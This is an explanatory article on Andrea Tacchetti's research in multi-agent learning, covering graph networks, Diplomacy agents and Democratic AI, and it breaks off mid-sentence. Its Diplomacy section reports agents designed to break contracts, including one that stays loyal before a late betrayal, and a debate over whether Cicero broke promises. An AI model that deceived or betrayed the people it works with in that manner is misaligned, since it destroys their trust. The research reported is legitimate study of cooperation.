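# Andrea Tacchetti on multi-agent learning, Diplomacy agents and Democratic AI

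## Vision research, graph networks and predicting what agents will do, 2013–2019

Andrea Tacchetti is a computer scientist at Google DeepMind. He studies systems in which several agents learn and act side by side, and how to design rules for such groups. With colleagues, he has built agents for the board game Diplomacy and trained a neural network to redistribute money in ways that people vote for. ML Anthology, an index of machine-learning papers, lists fifteen of his papers from 2013 to 2024, all with co-authors.

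Tacchetti worked in the engineering department of CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, before he earned a doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He joined DeepMind in 2017. His latest documented post is staff research scientist, working on safety for Gemini, Google's family of AI models. The exact date of this post isn't documented, but it cannot be earlier than 2023, when Google formed Google DeepMind and announced Gemini.

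### From software to vision

Tacchetti's first machine-learning publication of note, *GURLS* (Tacchetti, Mallapragada and colleagues, 2013), presented a free software library for supervised learning, which means fitting a model to examples labelled with the right answer. The library uses regularised least squares, which finds the function that minimises the squared errors on the examples plus a penalty for large coefficients. This reduces to a system of linear equations, which existing routines could solve quickly. On one set of handwritten digits, the library matched the 98.3% accuracy of a rival toolbox in about half the time, though it was slightly slower on another set.

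Tacchetti's doctorate, under neuroscientist Tomaso Poggio, was about how people recognise an action, such as running, from any angle. Isik, Tacchetti and Poggio (2016), in *A fast, invariant representation for human action in the visual system*, recorded the magnetic fields of volunteers' brains while they watched short clips. They found that the signals distinguished actions across viewpoints as early as within a single viewpoint (about 230 and 250 milliseconds, no significant difference). The brain therefore seems to discount viewpoint while it recognises the action rather than later. Tacchetti, Isik and Poggio (2017), in *Invariant recognition drives neural representations of action sequences*, then compared four artificial vision models and found that those better at recognising actions across viewpoints matched the brain recordings more closely.

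In his thesis, *Learning invariant representations of actions and faces* (2017), Tacchetti concluded from such results that the need to recognise things despite changes in their appearance determines how the visual cortex represents them. Four models and five actions are a narrow base for such a general claim, but the comparison gives it some support. At DeepMind, his papers moved from recognising what somebody is doing to predicting what will happen next, first for balls on a screen and then for agents.

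### Some terms from learning and game theory

In this field, an agent is anything that observes a situation and chooses actions, whether a program or a person. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose. In reinforcement learning, an agent improves its policy by trying actions, collecting rewards or penalties, and shifting towards whatever earned more. Rewards often arrive long after the move that earned them, so many systems also learn a value function, which estimates how well a player will do from a given position. A chess player makes this kind of estimate when judging that White has the better position without playing the game out.

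With a second agent in the world, an agent's best choice depends on what the other one does. In the stag hunt, an old example from game theory, two hunters each choose between picking apples and hunting a stag. A hunter who picks apples gets a reward of 5 whatever the other does. If both hunt the stag, they get 10 each, but a hunter who goes after it alone gets nothing. Each hunter's best response is therefore to do the same as the other. This gives the game two Nash equilibria, which are sets of strategies from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. Both hunters would prefer the equilibrium in which they hunt the stag, but if both are picking apples, neither can reach it without the other also switching.

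If apples are scarce, the hunters still need each other to catch the stag, but they also compete for the fruit. This is a mixed-motive setting, in which the participants' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Most of Tacchetti's later work concerns such settings.

In mechanism design, the players' interests are given, and the designer picks the rules so that self-interested play produces a desired outcome. The textbook example is a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Under that rule, nobody gains by bidding anything other than what the item is worth to them, so the auctioneer gets honest bids.

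### Graph networks

An ordinary neural network takes in a list of numbers, and its output depends on their order. This is a problem when the numbers describe a set of things with no natural order. In *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks*, Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues (2018) give the example of a network that has learned to find the centre of mass of a solar system from its planets listed in one order. It may fail when the same planets are listed in another order. Ten planets can be listed in more than 3.6 million orders, and in the worst case the network has to learn each one separately.

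Their remedy is the graph network, a neural network that represents entities as nodes and their relations as edges, and applies one learned function to every edge and another to every node. Their running example is a set of rubber balls, some joined by springs, moving in a gravitational field. Each ball is a node $i$ with an attribute $v_i$ (its position, velocity and mass). Each spring is an edge $k$ with an attribute $e_k$ (its stiffness), directed from a sender node $s_k$ to a receiver node $r_k$. A global attribute $u$ describes the whole system, here the gravitational field. One pass through the network updates the edges, then the nodes, then the global attribute.

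For the edges, a function $\phi^e$ takes the edge's own attribute, the attributes of the nodes at its two ends and the global attribute, and computes a new edge attribute, or "message":

$$e'_k = \phi^e(e_k, v_{r_k}, v_{s_k}, u)$$

In the example the message could be the force that one ball exerts on another through the spring. For the nodes, the network first pools all messages that arrive at node $i$, a set written $E'_i$, and then combines the pooled message with what it already has on that node:

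$$\bar{e}'_i = \rho^{e \to v}(E'_i), \qquad v'_i = \phi^v(\bar{e}'_i, v_i, u)$$

This corresponds to adding up the forces on a ball and working out its new position and velocity. Last, the network pools all the messages and all the updated nodes to revise the global attribute, which might now hold something like the total energy:

$$\bar{e}' = \rho^{e \to u}(E'), \qquad \bar{v}' = \rho^{v \to u}(V'), \qquad u' = \phi^u(\bar{e}', \bar{v}', u)$$

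In practice, the three $\phi$ functions are small trained neural networks, and the $\rho$ functions are fixed operations such as a sum, mean or maximum.

Reordering the list of balls changes neither the global output nor the prediction for any ball. The same $\phi^e$ handles every edge and the same $\phi^v$ every node, so a ball's position in the list doesn't affect how it is processed. Only the $\rho$ functions combine many items, and a sum has the same value whatever the order of its terms.

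Sharing the functions also reduces the amount of training data needed. A scene of four fully connected balls provides twelve examples of how one ball acts on another, and the trained network can run on scenes with more or fewer balls. However, somebody has to supply the graph. For some systems, which Battaglia and colleagues say include groups of agents, the data do not specify the relations. The simplest solution is to connect every pair of entities, but the number of edges then grows with the square of the number of entities.

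The paper makes a case for building structure into learning systems and unifies earlier designs. Self-attention, the central operation in the transformer networks behind today's language models, fits the scheme as a graph in which every word has an edge to every other. Tacchetti is seventh of 27 authors, and Peter Battaglia is first and corresponding author. One can't infer from this what Tacchetti contributed.

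Tacchetti was the second of six authors, after Nicholas Watters, of *Visual Interaction Networks* (2017), which describes a system for predicting the motion of objects from video. An encoder turns each run of three frames into a list of vectors, one per object. A predictor, built around an interaction network (a forerunner of the graph network), then computes how every object acts on every other and steps the list forward in time. A decoder turns each vector into a position and a velocity. Given six frames, the system produced plausible trajectories hundreds of steps long, and after 50 steps its average error was within 7.5% of the width of the frame.

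Two of the tests bear on whether modelling the relations between objects helped. When Watters and colleagues removed the part that computes interactions, performance fell in every simulated world except the one where objects drift and exert no forces. When they hid one of several balls joined by springs, the system located it to within 4% of the frame's width over the first eight predicted steps, using only the motion of the visible balls. The scenes were coloured discs on still photographs, and training used the objects' true positions, which a camera would not provide. Still, inferring a hidden object from its effects on its neighbours is close to what one would want from a model of agents.

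### Relational Forward Models

Tacchetti, Song and colleagues modelled agents instead of balls in *Relational Forward Models for Multi-Agent Learning* (2018). Tacchetti, Francis Song and Pedro Mediano share first authorship. The group presented the work in 2019 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. By then János Kramár had joined, making nine authors.

A Relational Forward Model receives a graph of the game at each time step and predicts what every agent will do next. It consists of three graph networks in a row. The encoder makes one pass over the raw graph and computes a first set of messages. The recurrent block gives the model memory by combining the encoder's output with a "state graph" from the previous step, and learned gates control how much of the old state it keeps. The decoder makes another pass over the result and outputs a prediction for each agent. Because the encoder comes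 before the recurrent block, the block's input already includes relations, so the model can remember the relation between an agent and a stag as well as their positions.

The team tried the model on three small grid games. In Cooperative Navigation, two agents have 20 steps to cover two tiles, and both earn a point whenever each is on a tile of its own. The Coin Game has twelve coins in three colours, two good and one bad, and each of the two agents knows only one of the good colours. They have ten steps and share the score, so each benefits from working out the other good colour by watching what its teammate picks up. The third game is a spatial version of Stag Hunt, with three stags, twelve apples and 32 steps. An apple is worth 5 to the agent that reaches it, and a stag is worth 10, but only when two agents step on it together.

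The team trained agents on these games by reinforcement learning until they stopped improving, then recorded 500,000 episodes of their play and trained the model on the recordings. Each agent, apple, stag, coin or tile was a node with its position, type, state (such as available or taken) and, for agents, last action. Edges ran from every object to every agent and between the agents. The edges carried no information at the start, so the model computed anything that appeared on them later.

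The team scored each model by the number of steps for which it predicted every agent's action correctly. All the models did about equally well on Cooperative Navigation, which is easy. On the other two games, the Relational Forward Model clearly beat Neural Relational Inference, an earlier design that is nearly identical except that it estimates which entities are connected from the recorded trajectories. Tacchetti and colleagues suspect that this is the wrong approach when a relation becomes important only as the game unfolds. Their model also beat an earlier attention-based design, which represents each relation with a single number instead of a vector.

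Two models without relations came last. One was the same architecture with every edge removed except those from a node to itself, so an agent's node received only a pooled summary of the rest of the arena. Its poor result is unsurprising. The other result is more informative, because that model, a conventional network with a memory, did badly even though it received the same facts about every entity in one long list. In these games, then, most of the information that helps predict what an agent will do is in its relations to the things around it, and a network that has to learn those relations from a list is at a disadvantage.

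### Reading influence from the graph

The more original part of the paper is about what researchers can learn from the model once it predicts well. Tacchetti and colleagues propose two tools for this, which need only recordings of the agents' behaviour and no access to their internals.

The first tool is the size of a message, measured as the length $\lVert e'_k \rVert$ of the vector on an edge. In the Stag Hunt, the size of the message from an apple or a stag to an agent predicted which of them the agent would move towards or away from at the next step. The size rose when a stag became available and dropped when the agents caught it. The messages between the two teammates also grew when a stag appeared, but did not change significantly when an apple appeared, which an agent can collect alone. Messages between the agents were larger when fewer apples were left (a correlation of −0.39), as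 one would expect of agents that compete for them.

Size shows how strong an influence is, and leaves open whether it is welcome. For that the team trained the model to predict each agent's return, meaning the reward it would collect until the end of the episode. In the terms above, this makes the model a value function. They then ran it twice on the same situation, once with the edge from agent 2 to agent 1 in place and once without it:

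$$\hat{R}^{a_1}_{\text{full}} - \hat{R}^{a_1}_{\text{pruned}}$$

A positive difference means that agent 1 can expect more given what agent 2 is actually doing, so agent 2 is helping, while a negative difference means that agent 2 is hindering it. Half of the training graphs lacked the edge between teammates, so that the model would not be tested on a kind of graph it had never been trained on. The difference was positive around the capture of a stag and highest just before it, when a teammate ought to be most useful.

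This second tool compares what the teammate is doing with what a teammate would typically be doing in that situation, so a partner who was always equally helpful would score zero. This is because the model without the edge still estimates the return for a two-player game, and it can infer the second player's probable position from everything else on the board.

The first tool also has a gap. Stags reappear at random, so a reappearing stag does cause the jump in message size, but the jump shows the predictor's response, which may differ from the agent's. Training rewarded the model for correct predictions but did not constrain what message size should mean, and the node update can discount a large message. The team found that message size correlates with influence in one simple game, where anyone can check the result against common sense. Where nobody knows the answer beforehand, a large message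 would be a reason to run an experiment, such as moving the stag and watching the agent. Tacchetti and colleagues suggest applying the tools to human behaviour, sports and ecology, but their evidence comes from artificial agents on small grids, with the whole board in view and every object already labelled.

### Agents that predict their teammates

The team also built a copy of the model into each agent, where it learned to predict the other agents' next moves while the agent was learning to play. The policy received these predictions as an extra image of the board. For example, if a teammate had a predicted probability of 0.7 of moving down and 0.3 of moving up, the squares below and above it were marked with those values. The team then placed one learner among teammates who had already mastered the game and measured how much practice it needed.

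| Game | With the predictor | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt, two players | about 600,000 steps | about 1 million |
| Stag Hunt, four players | about 500,000 steps | about 1 million |
| Cooperative Navigation | half as many steps as without | twice as many steps as with |

The figures for Stag Hunt are the number of steps agents needed to reach a score above 25. In the Coin Game, the agents with a predictor also learned faster, apparently because they worked out sooner which colour their teammate was aiming for. The team suspected that this game is simpler than it looks and that even the agents without a predictor played it almost perfectly, which left little room for improvement.

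Tacchetti and colleagues describe the result as agents learning to coordinate faster. The experiment is a little narrower, since only one agent in each game was learning and its expert teammates had stopped changing. Two beginners who keep adjusting to each other are harder to predict. The predictions alone also may not explain the gain. All agents could see the whole board, so the extra input contained no new facts, but the agents with a predictor received the board as a graph of labelled objects, while the plain ones received an image.

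Höpner (2020) took up that doubt about what the graph network adds in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Relational Forward Models*, a master's dissertation at the University of Edinburgh, and asked whether simpler methods of modelling teammates could do better. Tacchetti and his colleagues kept using the graph network, first inside agents for Diplomacy and later as the part of Democratic AI that decides how to share out money among players.

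## Diplomacy agents, with and without negotiation, 2020–2022

The board game Diplomacy, published in 1959, gives its seven players reasons both to cooperate and to betray each other, whereas the two agents in Stag Hunt have little reason to work against each other. In *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration*, Anthony, Eccles and colleagues (2020) trained agents for a version of the game without messages. Tacchetti worked on those agents and on a 2022 study in which they could negotiate.

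### The game and why it is hard to learn

The board is a map of Europe divided into provinces, 34 of which are supply centres. Owning more centres lets a player build more armies and fleets, and a player who owns a majority of the centres wins. Each turn, all players secretly write orders for all their units, then reveal them and carry them out simultaneously, without dice.

Only one unit can occupy a province, and all units are equally strong, so an attacker needs support from another unit to win a contested province. If France orders its unit in Paris to Burgundy and Germany orders its unit in Munich there too, neither gets in. If a French unit in Marseilles supports the move, France has two units against one and takes Burgundy. But if Italy attacks Marseilles from Piedmont in the same turn, the attack cuts the support and the units from Paris and Munich block each other again, so Germany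 needs Italy's help to keep France out.

In ordinary Diplomacy, players talk before each turn and may lie. In the "no-press" version they exchange no messages, so they can only signal that they want an ally through their moves.

A player has fewer than 100 legal moves in a chess position. In Diplomacy, Anthony and colleagues estimate that there are between $10^{21}$ and $10^{64}$ possible combinations of orders in a turn, so an agent cannot score them all. Go and two-player poker are zero-sum, meaning one player's gain is the other's loss, so an equilibrium strategy guarantees a certain result whatever the opponent does. That guarantee helped programs master both games. Diplomacy has no such guarantee because it has seven players, and a strategy that is safe against each opponent separately can still lose to three of them acting together.

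Until 2019, the best Diplomacy programs followed handwritten rules. Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) then trained a neural network, DipNet, to imitate the moves in about 150,000 human games, and it beat the rule-based programs by a wide margin. Further training with a standard reinforcement learning method made no significant difference. Anthony and colleagues got a similar result when they tried that method on their own network. Its win rate against the imitation agent it started from rose for about three million steps and then fell.

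### Sampled Best Response

Anthony and colleagues' solution starts from the best response to the other players' strategies. Computing one exactly is out of the question in Diplomacy, so they approximate it with a procedure called Sampled Best Response. It looks one turn ahead and works as follows:

1. Draw $B$ sets of orders for the six opponents from a policy that represents how they play. Each set, $b_k$, is a guess at what all of them will do this turn.
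2. Draw $C$ candidate moves $c_j$ for the agent itself from another policy. Each is a full set of orders for its units.
3. Play out every candidate against every guess, using the rules of the game $T$ to get from the current position $s$ to the next one.
4. Score each resulting position with the value function $\hat{V}_i$, average the scores for each candidate, and play the candidate with the highest average.

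The score of a candidate is therefore

$$\hat{Q}_i(c_j \mid s) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{k=1}^{B}\hat{V}_i\big(T(s,(c_j,b_k))\big)$$

In an invented example, France moves from Paris to Burgundy and can order its unit in Marseilles either to support that move or to capture the supply centre in Spain. The procedure has drawn three guesses about what Germany and Italy will do, and the numbers are France's estimated chances of winning from each resulting position.

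| Order for Marseilles | Germany and Italy stay put | Germany moves to Burgundy | Germany moves to Burgundy and Italy attacks Marseilles | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support Paris | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Move to Spain | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.17 |

Moving to Spain is better if the neighbours are passive, but it leaves Marseilles open to Italy. France chooses to support Paris, which scores slightly higher. Both options are tested against the same three guesses about what the other players will do, so neither can score higher merely because it faced milder opponents.

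The method cannot find a strong move that the candidate policy never proposes, and a plan that pays off in three turns helps only if the value function already rates it highly. In training, the team used 16 candidates and only two guesses about the opponents.

### Three ways to iterate

One round of Sampled Best Response improves on the policy it starts from. To improve the policy further, the team used policy iteration. They first trained a policy and a value function on human games. Then they had agents play many games using Sampled Best Response, trained new networks to predict the moves it chose and the games' results, and repeated the process with the new networks.

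The main choice is which opponents to respond to. Iterated best response always responds to the latest policy, so it can go round in circles, as in rock-paper-scissors, where paper beats rock, scissors beat paper and rock beats scissors. Fictitious play, a method from the 1950s, instead responds to the average of everything the opponents have played so far. In two-player zero-sum games, the players' average strategies then converge to a Nash equilibrium. For games with more players, Anthony and colleagues proved a weaker result, that an idealised version of the method converges to a state in which no player would have done better by committing to one fixed action throughout.

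The team built two approximations of fictitious play for Diplomacy. In FPPI-1 (Fictitious Play Policy Iteration), a single network learns to imitate the average of all best responses so far, so it keeps copying old, weak moves after better ones are available. It also predicts each player's orders separately, which loses the correlations between opponents' strategies. In FPPI-2, the network imitates only the newest best response. To average over past strategies, the procedure picks a saved network from a random earlier round and draws all six opponents' orders from it. The candidates and the value function can then come from the latest and strongest networks.

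Iterated best response did better than the theory suggests. The team studied this in Colonel Blotto, a game about dividing coins among battlefields that is small enough for exact calculation. The method made no progress with exact best responses, since each new strategy was a single fixed division of coins that an opponent could beat. It improved dramatically with sampled best responses, because sampling varies the moves it chooses and a network that learns from those moves becomes less predictable.

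### One against six

To compare two agents, the team put one copy of the first into a game with six copies of the second. A win earned one point, and if the game reached a time limit, the surviving players shared the point. Seven equally strong players would each average one seventh of a point, or 14.3%.

| Agent | Its score against six DipNets | DipNet's score against six of it | Its score against six FPPI-2 agents |
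|---|---|---|---|
| DipNet | 14.2% | 14.2% | 0.8% |
| FPPI-1 | 26.4% | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| Iterated best response | 20.7% | 1.8% | 10.9% |
| FPPI-2 | 19.4% | 0.8% | 12.7% |

All three new agents clearly beat DipNet. A lone FPPI-2 agent falls short of 14.3% against six others because the lone agent and the other six came from different training runs. The paper's text describes FPPI-2 as the best lone agent against every opponent, but its table shows that FPPI-1 did better against DipNet, by seven percentage points, and against the team's own imitation agent. The version in the 2020 conference proceedings has slightly different figures but the same discrepancy. Six FPPI-2 agents were, however, the hardest group for any lone agent to beat.

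The ranking depends on the opponents because Diplomacy rewards fitting in with the other players. Half of FPPI-2's candidate moves came from the original human-imitating network. When the team left those out in a comparison reported in the appendix, the agent scored about the same against other reinforcement learning agents (17.4%, compared with 17.6%), but its score against six DipNets, which play like people, dropped to 13.2%, below an equal one-seventh share.

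The NeurIPS 2020 review of the paper raised a concern that the comparison with DipNet might be unfair. Training starts from an imitation of human play and immediately computes a best response to it, so the agents might have learned a trick that works against imitators. The conference version addresses this with games against Albert, the strongest rule-based program. Against six Alberts, FPPI-2 scored 68.7% and DipNet scored 42.0%, with a margin of error of five points. Albert plays quite differently from DipNet, so a narrow trick is unlikely to explain FPPI-2's results. The paper reports no games against people.

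### Cycling and exploitability

The team also tested whether training had merely cycled between strategies, which a high score against DipNet can't rule out. They took networks saved at different points of one training run and had them play each other. In nearly every case, a later network beat all earlier ones in one-against-six games. They also analysed a "meta-game" in which each of seven players picks one saved network to play for them. An approximate equilibrium of this game put most of the weight on the most recent network, whereas cycling would have spread the weight over old and new ones.

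Such an equilibrium is expensive to compute. Gemp and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-based Approximation of Nash in Large Many-Player Games via Gradient Descent*, a nine-author paper that includes Tacchetti, extended the analysis from 5 saved networks to 21. Seven players choosing among 21 networks can produce about 1.8 billion line-ups, and estimating the win rates for all of them would take over 100 million games even after merging line-ups that differ only in who picked what. Their method minimises the total amount that players could gain by switching strategy alone:

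$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_k \big[u_k(\mathrm{BR}_k, x_{-k}) - u_k(x_k, x_{-k})\big]$$

Here $x_k$ is player $k$'s mix of networks, $x_{-k}$ the other players' mixes, $u_k$ the player's win rate and $\mathrm{BR}_k$ the best response. The sum is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium. The method first adds a large bonus for choosing at random, which makes the equilibrium trivial, then gradually shrinks the bonus while adjusting the mixes. It simulates games only as it needs them. For the 21 networks, it got the estimated sum below 0.03 with less than 2.5% of the games, and again gave more weight to networks from later in training. The sampling introduces a bias, so there is no proof that the method always reaches an equilibrium.

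To test whether their improved agents still had exploitable weaknesses, Anthony and colleagues used Sampled Best Response as an attacker against six copies of a trained agent. The strongest attacker won 48% of its games, more than three times an equal share, and training the victim further did little to reduce this. Training did help against attackers that had only a few samples of the victim's play and no access to its value function, which is closer to what a human opponent would know. The attackers only approximate a best response, so a better one might win more than 48%.

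### Tacchetti's part

The paper lists who did what, so Tacchetti's role is clearer than in the earlier work on graph networks. He is third of 14 authors, after the joint first authors Thomas Anthony and Tom Eccles. He was one of six people who designed and implemented the learning algorithm, and one of eight who designed and implemented the evaluation methods. He was also one of six who improved the neural network, and his initials come first in that list.

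Like DipNet, that network processes the board with a graph network whose nodes are provinces. The team also used a graph network to produce the orders, choosing them province by province based on those already chosen. This and other changes raised the network's accuracy in predicting human moves by four to five percentage points. But the most accurate version played worse than the one before it. In some games it ordered every unit to hold, turn after turn, and could not beat even an opponent that moved at random. The team suspected that it had learned this from people who had abandoned their games. They kept the network because policy iteration relies on accurate imitation and Sampled Best Response easily corrects the repeated holding.

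### Contracts

The no-press agents could coordinate only by guessing what the others would do. Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*, gave them a way to make agreements. Tacchetti is fourth of the eight authors. The team kept the trained policy and value function fixed and added negotiation. There was reason to doubt that this would help, because in Diplomacy competitions for negotiating programs in 2017 and 2018, no entry's negotiation algorithm did significantly better than an agent that did not negotiate.

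A contract between players $i$ and $j$ is a pair $D = (R_i, R_j)$, where $R_i$ is the set of actions that $i$ may still take next turn and $R_j$ the same for $j$. The team tried two protocols for agreeing on one:

- In **Mutual Proposal**, the only contract on offer is peace, meaning that neither side enters the other's provinces or supply centres or helps anyone else to do so. It takes effect if both propose it. An agent simulates the next turn with and without the contract and proposes peace if its estimated chance of winning is higher with it.
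- In **Propose-Choose**, a contract fixes every order that both sides will give. Each player may propose one contract to each of the others, then chooses a single contract from all those that involve it. A deal needs both sides to choose the same one.

Under Propose-Choose, a greedy proposal is likely to fail because the other player has better offers. The agents therefore look for contracts with the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the deal with the largest product of the two sides' gains:

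$$\max_{(d_i,\,d_j)} \; (d_i - d_i^0)(d_j - d_j^0)$$

Here $d_i$ is player $i$'s chance of winning under the deal and $d_i^0$ is its chance without one. Suppose one deal would raise the two players' chances by 4 and 1 percentage points and another by 3 and 2. The total gain is the same, but the products of the gains are 4 and 6, so the agents prefer the second, more even deal. A player who turns down one partner can often make a deal with another, so the agents estimate $d_i^0$ by simulating the bargaining among all seven players over several rounds.

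When contracts were binding, negotiating agents won more often than non-negotiating ones, by a factor of up to 2.49 under Propose-Choose and up to 1.56 under Mutual Proposal. Their advantage grew with the number of negotiators in the game. Both kinds of agent used the same policy and value function, so the difference comes from the agreements.

### Deviators and sanctions

In real Diplomacy, players can break their agreements. Kramár and colleagues next introduced agents that negotiate normally but may then break the contract. A Simple Deviator chooses its orders as if it had no contract. A Conditional Deviator assumes that its partner will keep the contract, looks for its best response, and breaks the contract whenever that looks advantageous. Even the Simple Deviator clearly outperformed agents that always kept their contracts, and the Conditional Deviator won two to three times as often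 as those agents.

The team then tested two kinds of agent that react to a broken contract, in both cases until the end of the game. Binary Negotiators refuse any further deals with the offender. This greatly reduced the Conditional Deviators' advantage, though they could still come out ahead when there were few Binary Negotiators in the game. Sanctioning Agents go further and try to make the offender lose. Instead of maximising their own value $V_i$, they maximise

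$$V_i - \alpha V_j$$

where $j$ is the offender and $\alpha$ sets how much they care about hurting it. The team used $\alpha = 1$, so a Sanctioning Agent would give up one point of its own chance of winning to take more than one point from the offender. When Sanctioning Agents were in the majority, Conditional Deviators won much less often than they did.

A Conditional Deviator is rather naive because it breaks a contract for the slightest gain and so makes enemies early. The team therefore built a Learned Deviator, which keeps its contracts until the immediate gain from breaking one is large enough and its partners are too weak to retaliate effectively. They tuned both thresholds for play against six Sanctioning Agents. The best version kept 99.8% of its contracts under Mutual Proposal and 99.7% under Propose-Choose, and won only 1.7% and 1.0% more often than a Sanctioning Agent, respectively.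 When it did break a contract, it did so late. Under Mutual Proposal, this happened on average at turn 82 in games of about 101 turns, and it won 53% of those games. Human players are also known for staying loyal for a long time before one decisive betrayal.

In *AI for the board game Diplomacy*, DeepMind's summary for general readers, Bachrach and Kramár (2022) described sanctions as helping to keep agents honest. Honesty here means keeping contracts because breaking them isn't worthwhile. The Learned Deviator had only two adjustable thresholds, which the team set by searching a grid of values. A cheat that could learn more freely might find better opportunities, so the small advantage of 1–2% is a minimum.

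Another weakness of sanctions is that an agent gives up its own best move to attack an offender, while all the other agents benefit from the deterrent. If Sanctioning Agents could go on learning, they might stop punishing offenders or start breaking contracts themselves. Kramár and colleagues examined both possibilities and found that a population of Sanctioning Agents is only close to an equilibrium. They suggest repeated games against the same opponents, reputations, or something like a court as remedies. In Tacchetti's work on Democratic AI, sanctions are built into the rule for sharing out the money, so no player has to sacrifice anything to impose them.

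### What overtook this work

Meta's researchers also built Diplomacy agents and tested them against people. In *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020) combined imitation of human games with a one-turn search. The search was based on regret minimisation, a technique from poker programs that shifts play towards actions that would have done better in the past. Their agent ranked in the top 2% of players in anonymous games on a popular Diplomacy website.

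Meta also trained an agent with no human data. It was superhuman in a two-player variant, but in the full game its strategy was incompatible with those of agents whose training had started from human games. FPPI-2 had a milder form of this problem without its human candidates. Wu, Lerer and colleagues dealt with the problem by training their agent, Diplodocus, to learn a model of human play and a good response to that model at the same time. In a 200-game no-press tournament with 62 human participants, two versions of Diplodocus came first and third in the ratings.

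Two weeks before DeepMind published its negotiation study, Meta presented Cicero, which plays the full game and negotiates with people in ordinary English. Cicero reached human-level performance, which DeepMind's agents could not attempt because only other programs could read their contracts. It is less clear how much Cicero's conversation contributed. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) covers two dozen games between Cicero and people, with over 200 hours of human play. Cicero consistently outplayed its opponents, but according to the USC Information Sciences Institute, whose researchers took part in the study, it won more through strategy than communication and still communicated less well than people.

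Researchers also disagree about whether Cicero was honest. Meta designed it to base its messages on the moves it was planning and described it as largely honest with its partners. Critics pointed to games in which it broke promises. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a lie. Cicero revised its plans during conversations, so it could make a promise sincerely and then break it when it gave its orders. Under Kramár and colleagues' definition, that is a deviation, whatever the agent first intended. Some false statements were probably mistakes. Diplomacy experts judged about 10% of Cicero's messages inconsistent with its plan or the state of the game, according to the USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *AI learns the art of Diplomacy*.

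By 2025, general-purpose language models were playing the full game against one another without Diplomacy-specific training. They can promise anything they can put into words, which makes sanctions harder to apply. A program can easily check whether an order is in a contract's permitted set, but somebody has to interpret a vague assurance of friendship to decide whether a player has broken it.

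## Democratic AI: a redistribution rule trained on votes, 2022

A mechanism designer needs a goal, and people disagree about goals when money is involved. An economist who wants the largest total income and one who wants the smallest gap between rich and poor will design different taxes. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) proposed letting the people who live under a rule decide. They trained a neural network to share out money in an investment game so as to win the players' votes. They presented this as an approach to value alignment, the problem of making an AI system behave as people want, including when they disagree. Researchers would no longer have to choose the values themselves, which they might do in a biased or unrepresentative way.

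Tacchetti is the third of eleven authors, after Raphael Koster and Jan Balaguer, who contributed equally. In the preprint, Koster and colleagues credit him and seven others jointly with conception, analysis, investigation and writing. They do not specify who built the graph network that shares out the money.

### The investment game

Four players play ten rounds. In each round, the "head" player receives 10 coins and the three "tail" players each receive the same amount (2, 4, 6, 8 or 10, depending on the version of the game). Each player privately decides how many coins to put into a common fund and keeps the rest. The fund grows by a factor of 1.6, and a rule then divides it among the players.

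Koster and colleagues compared their network with three rules from political philosophy. Let $c_i$ be player $i$'s contribution, $e_i$ the player's endowment and $C$ the sum of all contributions. The payout $y_i$ is then

$$\text{strict egalitarian: } y_i = \frac{1.6\,C}{4} \qquad \text{libertarian: } y_i = 1.6\,c_i \qquad \text{liberal egalitarian: } y_i = 1.6\,C\,\frac{c_i/e_i}{\sum_j c_j/e_j}$$

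The strict egalitarian rule pays everyone the same amount. The libertarian rule pays people in proportion to the coins they put in, and the liberal egalitarian rule pays them in proportion to the fraction of their endowment they put in.

Suppose the tail players have 2 coins each and contribute both, while the head player contributes 5 of its 10. The contributions total 11 coins, and the fund grows to 17.6.

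| Rule | Payout to the head player | Payout to each tail player | Head player's total, with the 5 coins it kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 4.4 | 4.4 | 9.4 |
| Libertarian | 8.0 | 3.2 | 13.0 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 2.5 | 5.0 | 7.5 |

Under the strict egalitarian rule, a contributed coin grows to 1.6 coins but returns only 0.4 coins to the giver, so every player gains by free riding on the others' contributions. The libertarian rule removes this incentive because each contributed coin returns 1.6 coins to the giver, but the player who starts with the most also gains the most.

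The liberal egalitarian rule has a different weakness. The head player in the example put in 5 coins and got 2.5 back. If it put in all 10, every player would receive 6.4, and it would still be worse off than if it had kept its money. Its best response is to contribute nothing. The fund then shrinks to 9.6 coins and each tail player gets 3.2, the same amount the libertarian rule would have paid them.

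People partly followed this logic. In a first experiment with 756 players, tail players learned to give more under the liberal egalitarian rule, while head players' contributions stayed flat. Head players also gave less when the other players were poorer.

### Training on simulated votes

The training took about ten million games, too many to play with people, so the team collected about 4,000 records of people playing under various rules and used them to train virtual players, neural networks that imitate how people contribute. A virtual player takes in everyone's endowments, contributions and payouts, retains information from earlier rounds, and predicts how many coins a person would contribute next.

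The virtual players also needed a way to vote. In pilot games, the best predictor of a person's vote was their payout relative to their endowment. The team turned this into a formula. If $R^A$ is the sum of a player's relative payouts $y_i/e_i$ over ten rounds under rule A, and $R^B$ the same under rule B, the player votes for A with probability

$$p(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-1.4\,(R^A - R^B)}}$$

The network that designs the rule receives the four players' endowments and contributions in the current round and outputs each player's share of the fund. It has no memory, so it cannot reward or punish players for what they did in earlier rounds. Because it is a graph network, it also cannot learn to favour a player based on how the players are numbered.

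In each training step, the virtual players played 512 games under the network's current rule and 512 under the liberal egalitarian rule, and the formula produced their votes. The team chose the liberal egalitarian rule for this comparison because it won a tournament run with virtual players. The tournament compared rules from a family that includes all three baselines and the mixtures between them.

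The training method then adjusted the network to get more votes, using a policy gradient, which estimates how a small change in the policy would affect the result. Here a change can affect votes in two ways. It alters the payouts for contributions that players have already made, which ordinary calculus can handle. It also alters what players will contribute later, and this is harder because they contribute whole coins, so their choices jump instead of changing smoothly. The quantity whose gradient the method follows has one term for each effect:

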